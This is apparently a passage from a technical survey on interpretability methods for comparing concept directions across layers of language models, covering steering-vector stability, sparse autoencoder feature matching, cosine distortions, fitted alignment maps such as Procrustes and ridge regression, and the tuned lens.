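Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, measure one concept, risk-taking, more finely. They asked whether the same internal directions control both what a chat model says about its appetite for risk and how it behaves in gambling tasks. For each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they built steering vectors for risk-taking in nine ways, using sources such as instructions to take risks, the model's own choices in a card game, and descriptions of bold or cautious people. They computed a separate vector at each layer where they planned to steer.

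In all four models, the absolute cosine between each vector and its counterparts at other layers was about 0.5 at a distance of two layers and close to the random level at eight. These numbers fit a steady decline. If the cosine halves every two layers, it is 0.25 after four layers, 0.125 after six and about 0.06 after eight, while random vectors in about 4,000 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of roughly 0.01. Halving over two layers corresponds to about 0.71 per layer, which is between Henry's average for the fastest step in a region (0.62) and the average at region boundaries (0.83).

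Unlike the others, one of the nine vectors kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even across 14 to 16 layers. To build it, Kocielnik and colleagues told the model to adopt a "risk-seeking and bold" or a "cautious and risk-averse" personality, let it write responses, and averaged the activations over the response tokens. They built most of the other vectors from activations at one chosen position in a prompt. They don't explain why this vector is more stable. Averaging over many tokens may remove whatever the model computes for one particular next word, leaving what is common to the whole response. Henry's directions also come from a single position, the last token, so part of the instability in both studies may come from this choice. But bold and cautious responses also use different words, so the stable vector may partly represent vocabulary. Computing one concept's direction both ways on the same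 texts would help separate these explanations.

Kocielnik and colleagues also compared different vectors, such as one built from instructions and one built from personality descriptions. They took the cosine between the two at each layer and then averaged the cosines. Averaging each vector over all layers first and then taking one cosine gave results that differed by a factor of about eight. They reject this method because a vector's versions at distant layers are nearly perpendicular, so their average doesn't represent the direction at any layer.

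That is a good reason for their choice, but it doesn't explain the factor of eight. Suppose two methods both give (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0, 1) at layer 20. Both averages are (0.5, 0.5) and their cosine is still 1, so something else must contribute. Signs are one possible cause. If two vectors agree at some layers and point in opposite directions at others, averaging the vectors lets the agreement and opposition cancel, while averaging absolute cosines does not. Comparing within a layer also works when layers don't share a basis. If every layer had its own arbitrary rotation, the two vectors at each layer would rotate together and their cosine would stay the same.

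The paper summarises its findings as "the frame rotates" with depth while the relations between vectors stay the same. If so, a single rotation could carry all the vectors from one layer to another. The evidence for this is limited. Vectors that affect self-reports are nearly perpendicular to vectors that affect behavior at every depth, but unrelated vectors in such a large space would be too. Vectors of the same kind also become more alike over roughly the first half of the model, which a rotation can't produce because it preserves angles.

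### Matching features instead of whole concepts

A concept direction combines many smaller components, which may be more stable than their sum. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Permutability*, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained separately on the layers of Gemma 2, a Google language model. For each feature, an autoencoder has a read direction in its encoder and a write direction in its decoder.

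The features of an autoencoder come in an arbitrary order, so the 17th feature at layer 19 need not have anything to do with the 17th at layer 20. The method, SAE Match, looks for the one-to-one pairing $P$ that makes the total squared distance between paired decoder vectors as small as possible:

$$\min_P \sum_j \left\lVert d_j^{(A)} - d_{P(j)}^{(B)} \right\rVert^2$$

The method uses only the autoencoders' weights and needs no text. It reorders features but does not change the coordinates of the residual stream, so the comparison is still direct. In slides about the work, Balagansky and colleagues state their assumption that most features stay the same during the forward pass and that a feature has the same embedding at different layers.

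Differences in scale complicate direct comparison, because activations grow longer with depth while the decoder vectors keep similar lengths. Each feature in these autoencoders is inactive when its input is below a threshold $\theta$, and these thresholds also grow with depth. Balagansky and colleagues therefore multiply each feature's decoder vector by its threshold and divide its encoder weights by the same value. A feature with decoder vector (1, 0), threshold 2 and activation 6 becomes one with decoder vector (2, 0), threshold 1 and activation 3. It still contributes (6, 0), but its decoder vector now reflects the scale of the layer.

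This correction doesn't change the cosine between any two features. It changes which pairs count most. In a one-to-one pairing the squared lengths add up to the same total whatever the pairing is, so minimising the squared distance means maximising the sum of dot products. If the original decoder vectors have length one, that sum is

$$\sum_j \theta_j^{(A)}\,\theta_{P(j)}^{(B)}\,\cos\!\left(d_j^{(A)}, d_{P(j)}^{(B)}\right)$$

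and features with high thresholds carry the most weight.

To check the pairings, Balagansky and colleagues had a language model compare written descriptions of the paired features and label them as the same, possibly the same, or different. Pairs with a small distance between their decoder vectors tended to have similar meanings, and the scale correction improved the matches. They conclude that features persist over several layers. Before layer 10, however, the language model labeled hardly any pairs "same". They suspect the main cause is the large variation in the number of active features between the autoencoders at those layers. The lack of matches may therefore be due more to the autoencoders than to Gemma 2. Some of the early pairs still tended to activate together.

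The method gives every feature a partner, even if the feature has no counterpart at the other layer, so a pairing alone is not evidence that a feature persists. That evidence comes from the distances between paired features and from their descriptions. Matching on decoder vectors alone worked about as well as matching on encoder and decoder weights together, but matching on encoder weights alone worked poorly. This fits the idea that write directions carry over between layers more readily than read directions, which have to adjust to everything else in the residual stream.

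Persistent features are compatible with an unstable concept direction. If an autoencoder rebuilds activations accurately, the difference of means is approximately

$$\Delta\mu \approx \sum_j \left(\bar f_j^{\,+} - \bar f_j^{\,-}\right) d_j$$

where $\bar f_j^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_j^{\,-}$ are the average activations of feature $j$ in the two classes. The sum can change direction while every $d_j$ stays the same, because the weights in front of them change. At layer 10 the formality direction might depend mostly on features for contractions and slang, and by layer 20 features for polite phrasing might outweigh them. An autoencoder trained on several layers at once, which uses one set of decoder vectors for all of them, would make this easier to see.

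### What distorts the raw numbers

Properties of the activations that have nothing to do with the concept can also make a raw cosine misleading. The most important are a mean that all activations share, activation lengths that grow with depth, and a few coordinates with very high variance. They affect whole activations and differences of means quite differently.

When whole activations at two layers share a large mean, their cosine can be high even if the parts specific to a sentence are unrelated. Suppose every activation contains (10, 0, 0), and a particular sentence adds (0, 1, 0) at layer 10 and (0, 0, 1) at layer 20. The two activations have a cosine of 0.99, although the parts specific to the sentence are perpendicular. Subtracting each layer's average activation, which is called centring, brings the cosine to 0. A difference of means doesn't need centring if both classes share the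 same mean component, because the subtraction cancels it. But if the formal sentences are much longer than the informal ones and activations drift with position in the text, part of that drift remains in the difference. A vector made by averaging only the formal sentences, with nothing subtracted, keeps the whole shared component.

Growth in length has no direct effect on a cosine, which ignores the lengths of both vectors. It does affect methods that use squared distances, which is why SAE Match needs its correction, and it affects averages over layers. Kocielnik and colleagues report that the raw lengths of their vectors vary more than a hundredfold across layers, so an unscaled average would mostly reflect the layers with the longest vectors. They scale each vector to length one before averaging. This works equally well for activations and for differences of means, and it needs no learned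 map. But scaling can't undo a change of direction. If a difference of means grows because later layers add long new components, those components lower the cosine even after scaling.

Coordinates with very high variance can dominate the cosine between whole activations. Taking a difference of means cancels their constant part, but their variation doesn't cancel exactly in a finite sample. For example, if a coordinate has a standard deviation of 20 and no connection to formality, the means of two classes of 250 independent sentences will typically differ by about 1.8 in that coordinate by chance. Because the skip path copies the coordinate forward and the researcher uses the same sentences at every layer, the same chance difference can appear at both layers being compared. If the true formality differences at those layers are perpendicular and each has length 1, this shared error would raise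 the measured cosine from 0 to about 0.76, ignoring noise in the other coordinates.

Noise can therefore make a direction look more stable as well as less stable. A researcher can prevent the false stability by using half of the sentences for the earlier layer and the other half for the later one. The accidental differences in the two halves are then unrelated, so on average they don't raise the cosine. Henry's split-half cosine of 0.970 suggests that the problem is small in most of the models tested, at least at the layers where separation peaks.

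Sometimes a high-variance coordinate does differ between the classes, so it belongs in the direction. Researchers can report the cosine with and without that coordinate to show how much the result depends on it. They can also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Using one set of divisors for the whole model keeps equal vectors at two layers equal, although it changes the angles between unequal vectors. Using a separate set for each layer amounts to a simple fitted map. It can make identical vectors look different, because the covariance of the activations also drifts with depth, as the tuned-lens paper found.

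### What a low cosine leaves open

Once a researcher has dealt with these distortions, a low cosine shows that the concept's average contribution to the stream points in different directions at the two layers, but not that those directions affect the output differently. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features with perpendicular decoder vectors can have the same first-order effect on a model's output. For example, if the output is the sum of two entries, pushing along (1, 0) raises it by the same amount as pushing along (0, 1). The proof concerns features at the same place in a model. Directions at different layers pass through different numbers of blocks before reaching the output, so their effects have to be measured.

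Nor does a low cosine distinguish an earlier vector that survives beside larger additions from one that later layers cancelled, as when the formality difference (4, 0) became (4, 40) or (0, 3). The researcher can tell these cases apart without a learned map by keeping the raw lengths. Let $\Delta_l$ and $\Delta_m$ be the differences of means at an earlier and a later layer, before scaling. The share of the earlier difference that remains is

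$$\frac{\Delta_l \cdot \Delta_m}{\Delta_l \cdot \Delta_l} = \cos(\Delta_l, \Delta_m)\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_m\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l\rVert}$$

This gives 1 for (4, 40) and 0 for (0, 3). It is a net figure, so it also gives 1 if one block erases the vector and a later block writes it back. Henry and Kocielnik et al. both scale their directions to length one before comparing them, so their cosines alone aren't enough to calculate this figure.

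The lengths of the difference vectors could greatly change how one reads the risk-taking results. Suppose no block removes anything, and every addition is perpendicular to what is already there. For the cosine to halve every two layers, the difference vector must double in length every two layers. After eight layers it is 16 times as long, and its cosine with the original is about 0.06, close to the random level, even though the whole original vector is still present. Growth on this scale is possible, given the hundredfold variation in raw lengths. If the activations as a whole grew just as much, normalisation would leave the original vector with only a sixteenth of its former strength in the input to the next block, so it could have little influence despite still being present.

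In three models, Henry deleted a concept's direction only in its shallower regions and measured the separation at the end of its deepest region. The separation fell in 37 of 42 cases, by about 15 to 40 percent on average, depending on the model. This is some evidence that the later separation depends partly on the earlier direction. The skip path may have carried that direction forward, or later blocks may have used it to compute something new in another direction.

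## How are maps between layers fitted to activations?

To fit an alignment map, a researcher runs ordinary text through the model, records the activations at two layers for the same token positions, and looks for the function that best turns the earlier activation into the later one. Let $x_i$ be the earlier activation in the $i$th pair and $y_i$ the later one. The usual maps have the form $x \mapsto Ax + b$, with a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$, and minimise the squared error

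$$\sum_i \lVert A x_i + b - y_i \rVert^2$$

(Other maps, such as the tuned lens, are fitted to reproduce the model's output instead.) Maps fitted to activations differ in which matrices they allow, from a single fixed matrix to any matrix. This choice can change the cosine between two concept directions as much as the decision to use a map does.

### Identity, scale and diagonal maps

The identity map sets $A = I$ and $b = 0$, so there is nothing to fit. A direct comparison is the cosine after this map, and the bare skip path justifies it.

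A slightly freer map adds an offset and multiplies the whole vector by one number $s$. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the average activations at the two layers, and $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde y_i$ for the activations after subtracting them. The best values are

$$s = \frac{\sum_i \tilde x_i \cdot \tilde y_i}{\sum_i \lVert \tilde x_i \rVert^2}, \qquad b = \bar y - s\,\bar x$$

A map with one positive scale factor and an offset can only account for a shifted mean and a uniform change in length between layers. It can greatly improve the match between whole activations, but the cosine between concept directions stays exactly the same as in the direct comparison. This is because the offset cancels when the researcher subtracts one class mean from the other, and a positive scale factor doesn't change the angle.

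For every map below, the best offset is $\bar y - A\bar x$, so a researcher can subtract the means first and fit only $A$.

A diagonal map gives each coordinate its own scale factor, which is the slope of a simple regression of that coordinate at the later layer on the same coordinate at the earlier one:

$$a_j = \frac{\sum_i \tilde x_{ij}\,\tilde y_{ij}}{\sum_i \tilde x_{ij}^2}$$

A diagonal map assumes that coordinates still correspond between layers and only their sizes have changed. This suits a post-norm model, where learned gains stretch some coordinates of the residual stream more than others. In a model without such gains on the skip path, the result is harder to interpret because it depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Rotating the entire model changes the best diagonal map, whereas the other maps in this section rotate with the model.

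### Deriving the best rotation

The orthogonal Procrustes map is the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings the earlier activations as close as possible to the later ones:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \sum_i \lVert Q\tilde x_i - \tilde y_i \rVert^2$$

Expanding the square gives

$$\sum_i \lVert \tilde x_i \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert \tilde y_i \rVert^2 - 2\sum_i \tilde y_i \cdot Q\tilde x_i$$

A rotation preserves length, so only the last term depends on $Q$, and the best $Q$ makes the sum of dot products as large as possible. That sum equals $\text{tr}(Q^\top C)$, where $C = \sum_i \tilde y_i \tilde x_i^\top$ is the cross-covariance matrix and the trace $\text{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries.

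The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a product $C = UDV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $D$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_j \geq 0$. The trace of a product doesn't change when its last factor moves to the front, so

$$\text{tr}(Q^\top U D V^\top) = \text{tr}(V^\top Q^\top U D) = \sum_j z_{jj}\,\sigma_j, \qquad Z = V^\top Q^\top U$$

$Z$ is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is orthogonal itself, which means that none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every $z_{jj}$ is 1. In that case $Z = I$, and solving for $Q$ gives

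$$Q = UV^\top$$

The singular values measure how strongly each pair of directions at the two layers varies together, but $Q$ does not include them. Using this map assumes that the two clouds of activations have the same shape and differ only in orientation. If the later cloud is also uniformly larger, the researcher can multiply $Q$ by $\sum_j \sigma_j / \sum_i \lVert \tilde x_i \rVert^2$ without changing the rotation.

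When there are fewer pairs than coordinates, some singular values are zero, and the data do not determine the rotation in the corresponding directions. Murphy and Brostow restrict the map to the subspace that the data determine, so it drops the rest of the vector.

The skip path has a useful consequence here. With $\tilde f_i$ for what the layers in between add, $\tilde y_i = \tilde x_i + \tilde f_i$ and

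$$C = \sum_i \tilde x_i \tilde x_i^\top + \sum_i \tilde f_i \tilde x_i^\top$$

If the additions are uncorrelated with the earlier activation, the second sum is zero. The remaining matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so $U$ and $V$ are equal and the best rotation is the identity, however much the layers added. The Procrustes map therefore differs from the identity only when the additions correlate with the earlier activation.

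### Full and low-rank matrices

An affine translator allows any matrix. Researchers usually fit it by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large entries:

$$\min_A \sum_i \lVert A\tilde x_i - \tilde y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_F^2, \qquad A = C\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad K = \sum_i \tilde x_i \tilde x_i^\top$$

Here $\lVert A \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary least squares. The map assumes only that a matrix can predict the later activation from the earlier one. The penalty matters because a full matrix has enough entries to fit noise in the sample, especially in directions where the earlier activations hardly vary. Researchers choose $\lambda$ using held-out text. Murphy and Brostow choose the value that maximizes the cosine between predicted and actual vectors, which suits a comparison of directions better than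 minimizing squared error.

Substituting the residual update into the least-squares solution gives

$$A = I + \Big(\sum_i \tilde f_i \tilde x_i^\top\Big) K^{-1}$$

The best linear map $A$ from $x_i$ to $y_i$ is the identity plus the best linear prediction of what the layers add. Standard ridge regression shrinks $A$ towards zero, as if the two layers were unrelated, but the skip path makes the identity the natural default. Regressing $y_i - x_i$ on $x_i$ with the same penalty, then adding the identity to the fitted matrix, shrinks $A$ towards the identity instead.

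Ridge regression and Procrustes are closely related. As the penalty grows, the ridge solution approaches $C/\lambda$, and Murphy and Brostow point out that the orthogonal part of $C$ is exactly the Procrustes rotation. The regression can amplify low-variance directions when the penalty is light, but a heavy penalty suppresses this.

A low-rank map restricts $A$ to a product of a tall matrix and a wide one, so that everything passes through $r$ dimensions. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) sets $r$ to 1 percent of the model's width and fits both factors by gradient descent on the squared error, using activations from random token positions. A closed-form solution instead computes the full least-squares map and keeps only the $r$ directions in which its predictions vary most. The paper uses these maps to predict the model's output without running the remaining layers, where a small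 map is a practical advantage. The low rank is a serious limitation for comparing concept directions, because the map discards whatever lies outside its $r$ dimensions and can't represent the identity. Adding a low-rank correction to the identity would avoid this.

In GPT-2's largest version, with 1,600 coordinates, the matrices have the following numbers of free parameters. An offset adds 1,600 to any of them.

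| Map | Free parameters in $A$ | At width 1,600 | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 0 | Every vector |
| One scale factor | 1 | 1 | Directions and angles |
| Diagonal | $d$ | 1,600 | Coordinate axes |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | $d(d-1)/2$ | 1,279,200 | Lengths and angles |
| Low rank ($r = 16$) | $r(2d-r)$ | 50,944 | At most 16 dimensions |
| Full matrix | $d^2$ | 2,560,000 | Sums and multiples of vectors |

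The low-rank map has far fewer parameters than a rotation, but it can stretch and shear activations and delete some directions, so parameter count is only a rough guide to how much a map can distort them. A rotation still has about half as many parameters as a full matrix, so a researcher should test it on held-out text too.

### How to carry a concept direction

Once the map is fitted, a write direction moves forward by $A$ alone, because the offset cancels. A read direction, being a set of weights, follows a different rule. Suppose $w$ is a probe at the later layer. Applying it to a predicted activation gives

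$$w \cdot (Ax + b) = (A^\top w)\cdot x + w \cdot b$$

so the same score at the earlier layer uses the weights $A^\top w$, with a constant that only shifts the threshold. The forward map thus carries write directions forward and read directions backward.

Carrying a probe forward requires a map in the reverse direction. Sadeghi and Becker fit this map separately, from the second model to the first, and multiply the probe by the map's transpose. They call this the probe law, and the rule for write directions the steering law. If the two layers have the same width, one could also invert $A$ and use the transpose of the inverse, but a reverse regression equals the inverse of the forward one only when the prediction is perfect. For example, if a single coordinate has variance 1 at both layers and a correlation of 0.8 between them, the forward and reverse slopes are both 0.8, but the inverse of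 the forward slope is 1.25.

A rotation avoids the problem because its inverse is its transpose. Fitting Procrustes in the reverse direction gives that same transpose, so both rules produce the same vector. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use a Procrustes map as a control to check whether their results depend on choosing the right rule.

Sparse autoencoders need both rules, one for the encoder's read directions and one for the decoder's write directions. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moves an autoencoder from one model to another by fitting affine maps in both directions. The reverse map takes an activation from the second model to the first, the autoencoder reconstructs it there, and the forward map takes the reconstruction back to the second model. Because both maps are affine, these steps are equivalent to a single ordinary autoencoder on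 the second model, with the reverse map folded into its encoder weights and the forward map folded into its decoder weights.

### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose the stream has two entries and a single block lies between the two layers. The block copies the first entry into the second by adding it there, so an activation $(p, q)$ becomes $(p, p+q)$. The true map is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

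Assume also that activations in ordinary text are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction. Formality's write direction is (1, 0) at the earlier layer, so it is (1, 1) at the later layer.

The direct cosine is 0.707, an angle of 45 degrees. For Procrustes, the cross-covariance matrix is proportional to $M$, and in two dimensions the angle of the best rotation satisfies

$$\tan\theta = \frac{C_{21} - C_{12}}{C_{11} + C_{22}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

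which gives 26.6 degrees. This rotation takes (1, 0) to (0.894, 0.447), whose cosine with (1, 1) is 0.949. Least squares recovers $M$ itself and takes (1, 0) to (1, 1), for a cosine of 1.000. The same change therefore looks large, small or non-existent depending on the map.

The read direction is unchanged, so the old probe (1, 0) still reads formality perfectly. Applying it to $(p, p+q)$ gives $p$. If a researcher mistakenly carried the probe forward as a write direction, it would become (1, 1) and give a score of $2p + q$, which mixes in the unrelated quantity $q$.

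We can add a second concept, sentiment, whose direction at the earlier layer is (0, 1). The block doesn't change sentiment's write direction, but the read direction has to change because the second entry now contains $p$ as well as $q$, and recovering $q$ requires the weights (−1, 1).

| Direction | Earlier layer | Later layer | Direct cosine | After Procrustes | After least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
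| Formality, write | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.707 | 0.949 | 1.000 |
| Formality, read | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment, write | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.000 | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment, read | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0.707 | 0.949 | 1.000 |

The Procrustes map improves two of the cosines and makes the other two worse. It has to rotate the whole space by one angle, and the angle it uses, 26.6 degrees, is a compromise between a direction that moved by 45 degrees and one that didn't move. An alignment map can therefore make an unchanged direction appear to have drifted. Least squares gives 1.000 in every row only because the example is noiseless and exactly linear.

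The compromise also depends on the text. If $p$ has nine times the variance of $q$, the best rotation is 42.0 degrees and the formality write directions have a cosine of 0.999 after alignment. If $q$ has nine times the variance of $p$, the rotation is 5.7 degrees and the cosine is 0.774. The block is the same in both cases, and so is the least-squares map, $M$. High-variance coordinates can dominate a Procrustes map even if they are unrelated to the concept.

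There are two common ways to reduce this dependence. One is to apply standard scaling to the coordinates before fitting, as *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) does when it connects the encoder of one network to the decoder of another. Between layers of one model, this scaling has the drawbacks of a diagonal map. The other is to make a linear map orthogonal after fitting it, which the paper also tests. In the example, this gives 26.6 degrees whatever the variances, because it starts from $M$ and not from the cross-covariance.

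### Fitted maps within one model

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted one of the first such regressions between every pair of layers in a language model. They tested whether it predicted later representations better than the identity map, which assumes that all layers "operate in the same linear space". They used 9,000 Wikipedia sentences for fitting and 3,000 for testing, and picked a random token position in each. For each pair of layers, they fitted a full matrix by least squares, without an offset or a penalty. The models were GPT-2 with 48 layers and BERT with 24. In BERT, they first replaced the token at the chosen position with a mask.

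Throughout both models, the matrix explained more of the variance at the later layer than the identity did. The gap was largest in BERT, where the identity failed completely between most layers. Yom Din and colleagues also replaced all the remaining layers with a matrix and checked whether the most likely next token was still the model's own first choice. In GPT-2, the matrix matched the model's choice 28 to 45 percent of the time in the early layers, and it beat the identity by more than 20 percentage points up to layer 44. In BERT, the identity almost never matched the model's choice in the first ten layers. Across 50 sentences and all of BERT's layers, human judges found 85.4 percent of the top five tokens plausible with the matrix and 52.8 percent with the identity.

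The maps also transferred reasonably well between kinds of text. Replacing maps fitted on Wikipedia with maps fitted on news sentences, or the reverse, changed precision by about 1 percent or less in BERT and lowered it by 5.5 to 8 percent in GPT-2. So a map fitted on one sample of ordinary text captures something general about how the two layers relate, although GPT-2's maps depend somewhat on the sample.

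These results are good evidence that a matrix predicts later activations better than copying does, but weaker evidence about whether directions need translating. Any shift in the mean lowers the identity's explained variance. If a coordinate has variance 1 and the later layer adds 2 to it in every sentence, the identity scores −3 and a map with an offset scores 1, even though every difference between two activations is unchanged. (A matrix without an offset can still correct a shift if some coordinate is nearly constant and can serve as the offset.) Yom Din and colleagues compared only the identity and a full matrix. Adding a scale-and-offset map and a diagonal map would have shown how much of the gain came from changes that leave directions alone. BERT is also a special case because it is a post-norm model.

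All these maps are also limited because they use activations from one token position at a time, while attention brings in information from other positions. In a 24-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues replaced individual parts of the blocks with linear maps and found that replacing attention harmed the predictions least. They suggest that later attention layers may add important information only in more delicate cases. They leave open why there is more linear structure than the residual connection alone explains.

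*Steering Awareness* (2025) includes the intermediate comparisons that were missing, at least for concept vectors. It fits maps on 140 pairs, each made of a steering vector and the corresponding difference at layer 41 of the same model, and tests them on concepts outside the fit:

| Map | Cosine on held-out concepts |
|---|---|
| Common offset only | 0.31 |
| One scale factor | 0.44 |
| Matrix and offset | 0.85 |

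Scaling can't change an angle, so 0.44 is in effect the direct comparison, and the matrix adds a lot. But the paper fits its maps to concept vectors, not to activations from ordinary text, so the result doesn't show that a general map between the layers would do as well. The offset doesn't cancel here either. It represents a response that all the vectors share, and the 0.31 shows that this response makes up a noticeable part of the later differences. For anger, the fitted map suppresses the concept itself and strongly promotes the token "Yes", which the model uses to report that it has detected steering. A map can therefore predict a later vector accurately even if that vector no longer mainly represents the original concept.

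Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, fitted Procrustes maps between the layers of a small transformer they had trained on logic problems, with eight layers and 256 coordinates. They added a known vector to each input token for every logical role the token plays, such as fact, premise or conclusion, so they knew the exact concept directions at the input. The cosine similarity between the activations and these vectors fell with depth, but rotating each layer back towards the input with a Procrustes map restored much of it. They fitted the rotations on a sample of the training problems and measured the similarity on separate validation problems.

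They conclude that each layer organises features non-linearly and also rotates the space. They may be right about the non-linearity, but the success of a fitted rotation is weak evidence that the layers rotate the space. The block in the two-coordinate example only copies a number, and Procrustes still finds a rotation of 26.6 degrees. Using the input layer as the target is also somewhat circular, because the role vectors are part of the input activations. The fit therefore partly trains the map to restore the same vectors that the researchers then look for.

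### Rotations and linear maps between models

Two studies from 2026 compare rotations with freer maps more thoroughly, but they do so between separate models. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, took small language models that had each learned a single language and asked whether a map could match a sentence in one model to its translation in another. They covered 36 pairs of languages with about 5,000 parallel sentences per pair, used 80 percent of these for fitting, and represented each sentence by a weighted average of its token activations. To score retrieval, they mapped a sentence into the other model and checked whether the vector with the highest cosine belonged to the right translation. The final layer gave these averages:

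| Map | Correct retrieval | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Affine, by ridge regression | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The affine map had the lowest error, but the rotation gave better retrieval. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because all the maps are fitted to minimise squared error, while retrieval depends on angles. Only the rotation is guaranteed to preserve the angles between the sentences' source activations. Regression can distort them because, when the source activations contain little information about a component of the target, the prediction with the smallest error lies near that component's average. Sentences that differ mainly in that component therefore end up close together.

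The rotation also worked better than the affine map in an intervention. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's activation for one country, rotated it, and used it to replace the activation for a different country in another language's model. This made the first country's capital more likely in 66 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the language. Patching in the receiving model's own activation for the first country did so in 76 to 98 percent. They left the affine map out of the main comparison.

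Murphy and Brostow compared maps using one vector per word, computed from the model's derivatives, that pushes the output towards that word. They fitted the maps on 6,000 words between 56 ordered pairs of models from different families and tested them on 300 other words. For each test word, they added the mapped vector to the receiving model, recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed, and compared these changes with those caused by the receiving model's own vector. The rank correlation in middle layers was 0.78 for a rotation and 0.85 for ridge regression. In late layers, it was 0.72 and 0.78. Their figure of 92 percent for the steering effect that a rotation recovers is the rotation's correlation divided by ridge regression's, so it doesn't measure the relative strength of the push. In late layers, the rotation made the steered word the top prediction at least as often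 as ridge regression did in 49 of the 56 pairs.

To find out what ridge regression adds, they tried a whitened rotation,

$$W = C_B^{1/2}\,R\,C_A^{-1/2}$$

where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the covariances of the vectors in the two models. The map first evens out the spread in the source model, then rotates, then restores the spread of the receiving model. The correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77, almost the level of ridge regression. Murphy and Brostow conclude that the remaining gain comes from rescaling axes and not from shear. However, a whitened rotation can itself produce a shear. In the two-coordinate example the true map $M$ is a shear, and a whitened rotation reproduces it exactly, because the later covariance already contains the effect of the copying. Their result does show that the spread within each model accounts for nearly all the stretching that ridge regression learns.

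Neither study establishes which map to use between two layers of one model. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so the identity map retrieves almost nothing and any sensible map is a great improvement. Within one model, the identity map is a plausible choice, so the main question is how much a fitted map improves on it. A rotation might even do worse than no map, as it did for two of the four directions in the example.

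Comparing layers also differs from comparing models because a later layer is computed from the earlier one, while two models process the same content independently. If two models arrange concepts similarly, a rotation can align their activations. Between layers, a block normally reads one direction and writes to another. This shears the residual stream, and a rotation can only approximate a shear. However, much of what a block adds may be unpredictable from a single earlier activation, in which case both fitted maps stay close to the identity.

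Neither study measures the cosine between a concept's write directions. Zhou and colleagues match whole sentences, and Murphy and Brostow's vectors are closer to read directions, since they contain the weights that determine how an activation affects a word's score. To choose a map for comparing concept directions, a researcher could fit the identity, diagonal, Procrustes and ridge maps on the same unlabeled text in one model, then test each on the same set of concept directions, scoring read and write directions separately.

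## What do the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens translate?

The tuned lens translates an activation into a final-layer vector that predicts the model's next token as well as possible. The Jacobian lens translates a small change in an activation into the average change it causes in the final-layer vector. Both map from a middle layer to the last one, but unlike regression and Procrustes maps, neither is designed to reproduce the later activation. Each carries over the part of a concept direction that is relevant to the model's output, and the rest may stay unchanged or disappear.

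### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

The logit lens decodes an activation as if the remaining layers added nothing, computing $\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_l]\, W_U$. This works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the top prediction was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

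They also found that the logit lens favours certain words whatever the text is about. To measure this, they averaged its predicted probabilities over a large sample of text and compared the result with the same average for the model's real predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By contrast, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

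One likely cause is that the later layers' additions don't average to zero, so when the lens leaves them out, the final LayerNorm receives an unusual vector. Belrose and colleagues therefore replace them with a learned constant $b_l$. This offset can greatly improve the predictions, but no offset changes a concept direction.

The next step is a learned matrix $A_l$, which completes the tuned lens:

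$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

$A_l$ is better described as a stand-in for whatever the remaining layers usually do to the activation. Belrose and colleagues call it a change of basis, but the skip path already gives all layers the same coordinates.

They fit a separate pair $(A_l, b_l)$ for each layer by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_l(h_l)\big)\big], \qquad D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

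where $p$ is the model's own distribution over the next token $v$. The loss is zero only when the lens gives exactly the model's probabilities. It doesn't matter whether the model is right, which discourages the lens from learning anything about the text that the model hasn't learned.

Every matrix starts as the identity, so the tuned lens is initially the same as the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, with a weight decay of $10^{-3}$. The resulting lens had much lower bias and lower perplexity than the logit lens in the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters.

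### Covariance drift and transfer penalties

The argument for a matrix came from the covariance of the activations, which records how much they vary along each direction. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of every pair of layers in Pythia 12B, using a cosine for matrices:

$$\frac{\langle \Sigma_l, \Sigma_m\rangle_F}{\lVert \Sigma_l\rVert_F\,\lVert \Sigma_m\rVert_F}$$

The numerator multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. From layer 4 onwards, two outlier coordinates vary so much that they dominate the result. Without them, the similarity falls smoothly as the layers get further apart. The covariance also often changes sharply at the final layer, and the logit lens decodes every layer's activations as if they came from that layer.

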